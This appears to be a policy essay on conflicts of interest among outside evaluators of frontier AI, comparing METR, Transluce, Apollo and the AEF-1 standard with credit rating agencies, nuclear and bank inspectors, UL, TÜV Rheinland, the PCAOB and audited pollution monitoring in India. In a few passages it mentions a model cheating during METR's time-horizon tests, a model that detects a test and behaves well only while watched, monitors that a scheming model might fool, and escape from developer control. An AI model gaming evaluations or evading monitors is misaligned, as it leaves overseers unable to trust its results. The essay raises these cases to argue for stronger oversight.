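The most awkward case is METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures, next to a "No" answer to the question about simultaneous employment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before.

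If the job talks biased the result, it isn't clear in which direction. The assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and evidence of faster progress might have pleased investors but alarmed regulators. The evaluators had plenty of room for judgement. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other developers' models. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Nobody has shown that the talks changed anything, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them. Still, readers can't see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust the evaluators' interpretation of it, even though one evaluator may have wanted to work for Anthropic.

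In the second case, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation soon afterwards, Curi reported. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a charity from which METR later split off. He went on to work for the American government's AI institute, which evaluates models.

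A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable reply, but board appointments usually take time to arrange, so it would help to know when OpenAI first approached him. The marriage matters more for METR's later work. When METR became one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators in November, the spouse of one of its investigators was already helping to govern the foundation. METR could solve most of this problem by keeping that investigator off OpenAI projects.

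People also move between developers and evaluators. An Anthropic employee left to join METR in 2026. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 and joined METR, whose Frontier Risk Report covered OpenAI and credited him for work on evaluations and infrastructure. Bak-Coleman complains that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also names Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of the same model.

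A former employee may judge a company too harshly as easily as too leniently. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham's parting message at OpenAI had described a tension between rigorous research and advocacy for the company. The Frontier Risk Report could have let readers judge for themselves by stating in one line when he left and whether he still held OpenAI shares.

Ties among senior people are harder to handle. An evaluator can take a junior researcher off a project, but its leaders decide whom to promote and which projects to accept, so their friendships can affect work they don't take part in. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges notes that METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work and that several prominent METR employees previously held prominent roles at Coefficient. Bak-Coleman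 mentions Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true and explain why evaluators have so many ties to developers, but being common doesn't make a tie less likely to influence someone.

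### METR's conflict policy

METR calls the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments its highest priority. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in the assessment any that remain.

METR staff assess a possible conflict of interest by writing down its full details and what the person involved contributed, then considering how publishing all of it would affect a reasonable outsider's trust in the assessment. This test covers far more than a checklist does, since a marriage, a friendship or a job interview can all reduce trust. Many readers would say the job talks reduced their trust, which is presumably why METR disclosed them.

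The weakness is that METR's own staff imagine what an outsider would think. They know their colleagues are honest and may find it hard to see how a friendship looks to a stranger. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. That would cost little compared with a single embedded evaluation, and METR could start with the projects where it has already disclosed a conflict.

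The others' published rules are more specific. Transluce bars evaluators with a significant financial interest in the developer, including one held through a spouse or dependent. Staff, board members and contractors who carry out or oversee an evaluation must report other possible conflicts, and Transluce then decides whether to exclude them or have someone check their work more closely. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) likewise excludes people with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. Both rules would be clearer if they said whether hoping for a job at the developer counts as a financial interest, since an evaluator who wants one has something to gain.

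### Rating analysts and their next employers

Credit rating analysts often leave to work for companies whose debt they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies to see whether the analysts had favoured their future employers.

For example, suppose two agencies both rate a company BBB. Over the next year, one agency's analyst raises the rating to BBB+ and then takes a job at the company, while the other agency keeps its rating at BBB. If the company's finances had improved, the second agency should have noticed too. One such case could be an honest difference of opinion, but that would not easily explain a consistent gap across many job moves.

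Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts gave their future employers inflated ratings before changing jobs, and market measures of credit risk suggested that those ratings had become less informative. The same analysts did not inflate the ratings of other companies they covered, so it is unlikely that they were simply more optimistic than their colleagues. The method misses analysts who inflated the ratings of a company that never hired them.

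Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found a more encouraging pattern at Moody's, where analysts who rated complex securities more accurately were more likely to get jobs at investment banks. Analysts who wanted those jobs therefore had a reason to do careful work.

Government lawyers show a similar pattern. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over false accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been more aggressive in enforcement, apparently because it showed how good they were, rather than going easy on defendants to please future employers. Washington was the exception, with some signs of leniency.

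These findings are compatible, because an analyst can do careful work on 19 companies to build a reputation and still be generous to the 20th, which is about to offer them a job. Among AI evaluators, this kind of favoritism could affect much more of the work, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a researcher might want to work at any of them.

A developer can also recognise an evaluator's skill in private. If an evaluator finds a hole in the monitoring, the company's engineers can confirm it the same day and will remember who found it. So the hope of a job probably encourages evaluators to search hard for faults, but it gives them much less reason to describe those faults bluntly in public, which would embarrass the people who decide whom to hire.

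### Recusal, waiting periods and the sale of shares

Recusal, which means keeping someone with a conflict off a particular project, is the easiest remedy, and other professions already use it when staff are negotiating for jobs. An American auditor who starts discussing a job with a client has to tell the audit firm and leave that client's audit. For federal employees, the rule is part of criminal law, so a CAISI employee who was negotiating for a job at Anthropic could commit a crime by continuing to evaluate the company. Federal ethics rules also generally keep employees off matters involving an organisation whose board includes their spouse, unless their agency gives permission. CAISI may be very exposed to political direction, but its staff work under tougher rules on personal conflicts than METR, Transluce or Apollo have published.

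An evaluator with several clients can recuse staff fairly easily. Suppose it has 12 suitable researchers and needs six for each engagement, the number Apollo sent to OpenAI. If three of the 12 have ties to Anthropic, they can join the OpenAI team, and the evaluator can still fill a team for each company. If Anthropic were its only client, those three would have no evaluation to work on.

Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods, often called cooling-off periods, for people moving in either direction between the AI industry and its auditors. American law already has one for financial auditing. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

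If a researcher earning $400,000 a year at an evaluator could earn $800,000 at a developer, a one-year wait before moving would cost them $400,000. The wait could also rule out most of the industry for that year, since anyone who worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report would have to wait before joining Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Some good researchers would refuse to become evaluators, and those who accepted might be the ones developers wanted least. An evaluator could reduce the burden by applying the wait only to staff who led an assessment or wrote its conclusions, or by paying staff during the wait.

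The restriction can be narrower for people who join from a developer, covering only work on their former employer. METR could hire an OpenAI researcher immediately and keep that person off evaluations of OpenAI for a year. A four-year ban modeled on the *PNAS* rule would be excessive, because the researcher's knowledge of OpenAI's systems would be badly out of date by the end. Four years is a sensible period for disclosure, which takes almost no effort.

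Selling the shares removes one conflict completely, but it takes time and can incur a large tax bill. Someone who leaves Anthropic for an evaluator before spring 2027 may have to wait until then to sell. When the government requires a federal official to sell shares, the official can usually postpone the tax by moving the money into certain diversified investments, but a charity's employee can't. On a gain of $2 million, the federal tax alone could reach $476,000. An evaluator could reasonably let a new employee keep the shares for a while, as long as the employee stayed out of assessments of that developer and its close rivals.

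### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Embedded evaluators face another problem, because even strangers who share an office for months tend to become friends. Regulators of nuclear plants and banks have dealt with this for decades. Bak-Coleman thinks the AI proposal borrows from nuclear inspection, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared it in September to placing supervisors inside banks.

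The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each site. They can walk around the plant and read its records without an invitation. The commission normally moves them after at most seven years to keep them objective, and bars them, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in the companies that run the plants.

These rules protect inspectors from some pressures, but they can't guarantee that anyone notices a fault. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had inspectors on site but had missed years of warning signs. Its managers had also let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to spare the owner expense, the commission's inspector general concluded. Rotating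 the resident inspectors more often would not have changed that decision, because it was made at headquarters.

Bank supervisors can quickly grow close to the banks they oversee. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why it had missed so much. One employee told him that supervisors working inside banks began to adopt the banks' point of view within three weeks. Another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, normally rotates the lead examiners of large banks every five years, which seems very slow compared with three weeks.

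Bank examiners have faced the same conflict over jobs. In 2004 a Senate investigation criticised the former lead examiner of Riggs Bank in Washington, who had advised against formal action over its weak money-laundering controls and later took a job at the bank. Congress responded that year by making senior examiners wait 12 months before joining a bank they had supervised.

The best evidence for rotation comes from lending. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a commercial bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, apparently because they would rather admit a problem themselves than let a successor discover it. Rotation can therefore improve reports before anyone moves, as long as officers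 know their successors will look at the same records.

An AI evaluator could copy this without waiting years. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI runs for four months, so a second team could take over at the next engagement and begin by rechecking part of the first team's work. But changing teams often wastes time. If a new team needs six weeks to learn a developer's systems, changing every six months uses up 23% of the available time, and changing every year about 12%.

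Rotating staff between developers could also spread trade secrets, a risk that hardly exists at nuclear plants, which don't compete by keeping research secret. OpenAI could reasonably object to an evaluator who had spent the previous year inside Anthropic, since even a careful person can't forget which methods worked. An evaluation group could instead move staff from embedded work to testing public models for a while. METR might manage that with its 25 technical staff, but a smaller group would struggle to spare anyone.

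## Standards and accreditation for evaluators

METR decides for itself whether a friendship or a job interview would reduce an outsider's trust in its work. In older professions, the people involved rarely make such decisions entirely on their own. In the United States, a firm that wants to audit listed companies has to register with a regulator, follow its written rules on independence and let its inspectors read the firm's files. The regulator can revoke the registration of a firm that breaks the rules.

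| Step | US audits of listed companies | Evaluations of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Compulsory; the regulator writes it and the SEC approves it | Voluntary; evaluators wrote it themselves |
| Admission | Firms must register | Anyone can call themselves an evaluator |
| Inspection | Every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients, at least every three years for most others | None |
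| Penalty | Fines or loss of registration | Loss of reputation, or of developers' invitations |

The missing steps will matter more from 2028, when developers covered by the Illinois law must hire an auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". In Europe, the AI Office has so far only held a workshop on the subject, reported in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

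### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, on December 4, 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards its staff contributed to. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules that apply to them, which is common in a young profession. But Transluce, the Forum's leading member, got 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

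AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. The evaluator completes a checklist about the conditions of the work, and nobody is assigned to check the answers.

Its ban on "organizational or financial control" by the developer excludes a subsidiary, but an ordinary fee is not obviously control. An evaluator that gets 5% of its revenue from a developer can easily afford to lose that income, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a developer that provides 60% has financial control.

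Besides answering the specific questions about competitors' stakes and simultaneous employment, the evaluator has to disclose any other potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation.

AEF-1 also sets conditions for the work itself (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*). The evaluator must at least be able to put its own questions to the model, and ideally can examine the model's internals. It needs enough computing power to experiment and follow up surprising results, and enough time to be thorough. The testers who complained to Axios about short deadlines might well fail the time condition through no fault of their own.

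Finally, the evaluator must control the scope, methods and presentation of its results. Even with that control, it may publish a report that readers cannot check. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

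Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data or model access had partial independence at most. An evaluation can therefore meet AEF-1's conditions even if the evaluator could not afford to repeat it the next year.

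### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum in November 2026, people involved in it pointed him to AEF-1, but it did not reassure him. He wrote on December 3 that the document runs to about 19 pages but leaves out what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest. The medical journal editors' policy, by comparison, is about one page long. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to the authors' own work.

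Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator whose conflicts of interest no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal. The evaluator co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from a charity belonging to one of the company's investors. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

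Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The employment question could cover the past four years and any job under discussion, and the rule on control could include competitors as well as the developer. The standard already covers shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly, and could add siblings.

The best defence of AEF-1 is its general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts even if the checklist doesn't mention them. METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, although it could truthfully answer "no" to the employment question. But the general rule leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant, and a conflict is much easier to overlook when nobody asks about it directly.

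Future access is a harder problem. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and he seems to be right. Disclosing that hope would hardly help, because nearly every evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation has it. Only the developer can remove the worry about losing access, for example by promising several years of it in advance, and AEF-1 does not require developers to do this. Disclosure would work better for his other objection, which is about donors' shareholdings.

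### The Forum's letter to developers

The Forum's letter of September 18, 2026 addresses developers directly. Besides Hinton, the signatories include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Transluce later reported more than 200 signatories. All signed in a personal capacity, and several, including Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, lead organisations that would do the work the letter calls for.

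Besides limiting ownership and other business, the letter rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. Developers should let in several evaluators with different expertise and allow them to say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. If METR and Apollo examined the same monitoring system and only one trusted it, readers would learn that they disagreed.

Evaluators should also be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. The developer could redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and critical intellectual property. Even under these limits, Anthropic could probably have justified most of its November redactions as protecting intellectual property, although it would eventually have had to lift them.

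The AI Evaluator Forum also wants protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. This protection addresses Bak-Coleman's point about future access better than AEF-1 does. The Forum wants evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and to be able to talk to staff candidly, one to one. OpenAI's list of pre-approved interviewees falls well short of that access to staff.

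Security measures can conflict with these conditions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict it once evaluators find something worrying. It suggests protecting secrets with company-managed devices and activity logs, but warns against giving the developer too much control over evaluators' notes. An evaluator who types notes on the developer's laptop has to trust the developer not to read them. Transluce's team at OpenAI will use devices that OpenAI provides.

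Evaluators can enforce the letter only by collectively refusing to work on worse terms, but Apollo began its pilot at OpenAI after saying that the terms did not meet its own standards.

### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, goes further by proposing institutions to enforce the rules. Under its proposal, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

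Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, the auditor gets more internal records, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. If audits weren't labeled by level, a company could present a light review as a thorough one.

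Each opinion would also state its assumptions and lapse when they stopped being true. An opinion on a model's safeguards might lapse within weeks if the developer changed the model.

The paper proposes an accreditation programme for auditors with several tiers and specialist endorsements, so a group could qualify to test a model's hacking skills without qualifying to judge a company's governance. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would supervise them and could withdraw accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Neither the programme nor the nonprofit exists yet.

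Miles Brundage, the lead author, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million. Its funders include Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and two of whose employees co-wrote the paper. AVERI has also taken donations from employees of leading AI companies, who, Brundage said, "know where the bodies are buried". Some of AVERI's funders therefore expect to sell what the paper recommends, or work for the companies that would be audited.

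### What accountants can check

In the White House accord, developers promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord never defines who qualifies or what independence requires. Two developers could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might judge safeguards it had helped to design, or issue a favourable report on a narrow question that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality reviews, and accounting and certification firms already have much of this in place.

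Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, but the criticism of the accord is fair. Some of the profession's rules are stricter than AEF-1's. For example, the international standard for firms that certify management systems generally requires a firm to wait two years before certifying a system it advised on.

In January 2025 Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them regularly and correct its failures. A company could meet these requirements and still have a model that can hack into a bank. Schellman's accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, is a nonprofit that charges fees to the firms it accredits, so it too is paid by the firms it assesses.

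Desai welcomes a joint scheme from AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), because it adds technical tests. It combines two parts:

- SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, using the AICPA's criteria.
- AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents, which includes new technical tests every quarter.

The AICPA, a membership body, is funded largely by dues, examinations and services to accountants. AIUC, a startup, raised $15 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents, and this business could reward accurate testing if insurers compare test results with later claims. The AIUC-1 standard mainly serves businesses that buy or sell agents, so certification would provide little evidence about whether an unreleased frontier model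 might escape its developer's control.

One reason process auditors may struggle with models is that a sample large enough to test a company's procedures can be too small to catch a model's rare failures. To check that a company cancels the passwords of people who leave, an auditor might look at 25 departures. If the company forgets one time in ten, the auditor has a 93% chance of finding a failure. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, a test of 25 tasks has a 2.5% chance of catching it. The auditor would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance, and even those would not help if the model detected the test and behaved well throughout.

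Many of the worst problems at developers have been failures of process. David Rein found that some of Anthropic's cloud jobs ran outside its monitoring. An accountant could find the same gap by comparing a complete list of jobs with a list of monitored ones, a routine check that requires no understanding of how models scheme. An accountant would find it harder to judge whether a running monitor can catch a model that is trying to fool it.

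Desai accepts that auditors and technical evaluators need each other and that neither is automatically qualified to assess everything. Joint teams, which Brundage and colleagues also suggest, could help. But if an accounting firm signs the opinion and subcontracts the model tests, the signing partner may be unable to tell whether the subcontractor left out an important test.

### Underwriters Laboratories

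AIUC's combination of standards and insurance has a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL began as a small testing laboratory that William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. Insurers paid when bad wiring burned down a building, so they wanted to know which products were dangerous.

Manufacturers later took over most of the cost by paying for tests and for the right to use the UL mark, which created the same conflict of interest as issuer-paid credit ratings. UL is still widely trusted, probably partly because its tests leave little room for judgment. In one UL flammability test, a plastic earns the top vertical rating only if, among other things, each sample stops burning within ten seconds of the flame's removal. Two honest laboratories should nearly always agree on the result, so manufacturers have little to gain by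 shopping around. UL also visits factories unannounced to check that the products still match the sample it tested.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires much of the electrical equipment in American workplaces to be approved by a laboratory it recognises. OSHA audits these laboratories, which include UL and several competitors, and can withdraw recognition. Its rules require a laboratory to be completely independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests, although those manufacturers pay for the tests.

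UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012. In April 2024 its nonprofit parent, UL Standards & Engagement, sold part of that company, UL Solutions, on the stock market for about $950 million and kept control. The parent also publishes UL's safety standards. It therefore decides what laboratories must test and profits when its subsidiary sells more testing, though competitors can test to the same standards.

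For AI evaluators, the lack of anything like the ten-second rule is more worrying than the sale. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied enormously depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. An accreditor could confirm that METR had followed its procedure, but not that any of the estimates was right.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

German factory owners began forming associations to inspect steam boilers in the 1860s, after a series of explosions. These associations grew into the TÜV companies, which now test products including cars and toys. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends copying the TÜV model for AI before a disaster makes it necessary. However, one of the companies, TÜV Rheinland, was involved in one of the worst failures of accredited certification.

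Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. European law required a certifier to approve PIP's quality system. PIP chose and paid the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which German authorities had designated for such work. A nonprofit association owns TÜV Rheinland, but the certifier earns its money from clients.

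TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the inspectors came. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined during those years. The purchase records would probably have revealed the fraud, since PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

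A French court convicted Mas of fraud. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too and that it had done what the law required. In 2017 the Court of Justice partly agreed, ruling that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine products, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence of a problem. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

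Official designation did not prevent any of this. It confirmed that TÜV Rheinland was competent to carry out a procedure, and that procedure let it rely on announced visits and a review of paperwork. The EU has since required certifiers of the riskier medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

AI evaluators could be deceived in the same way if they relied on documents and test results supplied by the developer. In June, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, and disclosed this. An accreditation standard for AI should require evaluators to reproduce some of the developer's results and to choose some of the records they examine without notice. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this, as long as the developer does not decide in advance which records and people they can see.

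### How American auditors do under inspection

*Frontier AI Auditing* models its "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that writes auditing standards, registers and inspects audit firms, and can fine or expel them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot threaten to withdraw the board's funding. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget and standards.

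In 2023, inspectors concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest firms. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, these firms had been under inspection for about 20 years. AI evaluators have never been inspected, so their failure rate could be considerably higher without anyone knowing.

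Inspection seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect audit firms and others in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

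In the inflation model for rating agencies, inspections discourage false results because they can expose them even when no product visibly fails. If only 1% of bad products failed visibly, an evaluator with $150 in future profits at stake would expect to lose $1.20 by inflating a result. If an inspector also reviewed one evaluation in four and recognised inflated results half the time, the expected loss would rise to almost $20. This assumes that the inspector is competent and honest, and that being caught in an inspection would cost the evaluator as much future profit as a public failure.

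The accounting firm KPMG, which was doing badly in PCAOB inspections, hired people from the PCAOB, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG staff then improved the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. An AI inspectorate would hire from an even smaller group of people, many of whom might later want to work for an evaluator or a developer.

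A body that accredits AI evaluators could also face political direction. The SEC can dismiss members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies, at will. It removed the chair in 2021 and asked the next chair to resign in 2025, each time after a new president had taken office. The next chair complied. The House of Representatives also voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate.

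The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but one in a dispute with the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation and its funding. Separate bodies for accreditation and funding would be safer, if there were enough qualified people to staff both.

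Any inspector would also need to see the evaluator's evidence. The PCAOB can legally demand an audit firm's working papers. But under OpenAI's published contract terms, an evaluator's work product is confidential, so an AI accreditor could not read it without OpenAI's consent. The accreditor could examine the evaluator's donor list and conflict policy, but not the material behind its most important findings. A law or a standard contract clause could change that, and the inspections would then be manageable. METR, for example, lists 15 reports in three and a half years, few enough for an inspector to read every file.

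## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

Accreditation can keep incompetent evaluators out of the market, but a developer can still hire the most lenient of those that qualify. PIP, for example, chose and paid a certifier that was officially designated. To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to choose the evaluator, pay it, or both. Current American rules let the developer do both.

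### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their models through internal controls, give the responsible staff enough authority, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the deal "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the government announced no way of enforcing it.

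The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's task force. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it had taken over. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

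Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. Four weeks is too short for a careful search, so most will probably hire a firm they already know. Anthropic might be able to cite its existing arrangement with Accenture. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the auditors may start a month before the companies' minimum standards exist.

### What independence means in the Illinois law

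Illinois followed California and New York in regulating large AI developers and was the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Campaigners also wanted audits in the two earlier laws, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that those provisions were dropped.

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the developer choose its own auditor. From 2028, the developer must "annually retain a third party", and no state body has to approve the choice. The developer may also pay the auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. OpenAI already promises its assessors that their payment will not depend on the results.

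Independence mainly means that neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the act does not define. Owning shares in the developer must count, but a large consulting contract or a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic might not. The act has no rule about shares held by an auditor's donors and no limit on how many years the same auditor can serve. A developer can replace an auditor after a critical report. The auditor does have to list the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

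The rules on access are stronger. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. But the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes its own redactions, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

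Much of the audit concerns whether the developer follows its own written safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. A company with a demanding one has a reason to want a lenient auditor, because violating the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The state's attorney general, who brings these cases, receives the redacted report. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity would probably worry it more.

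Illinois will also charge each large developer a fee to cover its proportionate share of the cost of administering the act. Since the state will already collect money from these companies, it could have set a larger fee, used it to pay auditors, and assigned the auditors itself.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on stopping audited companies from choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered certain heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. On paper the system had safeguards that AI evaluation still lacks. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

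The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable anyway. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 of the plants for new rules that lasted two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

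- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

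The colleges also made unannounced checks at some of the plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), and 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

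The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement came from firms responding to the new incentives, not from more honest firms joining the experiment.

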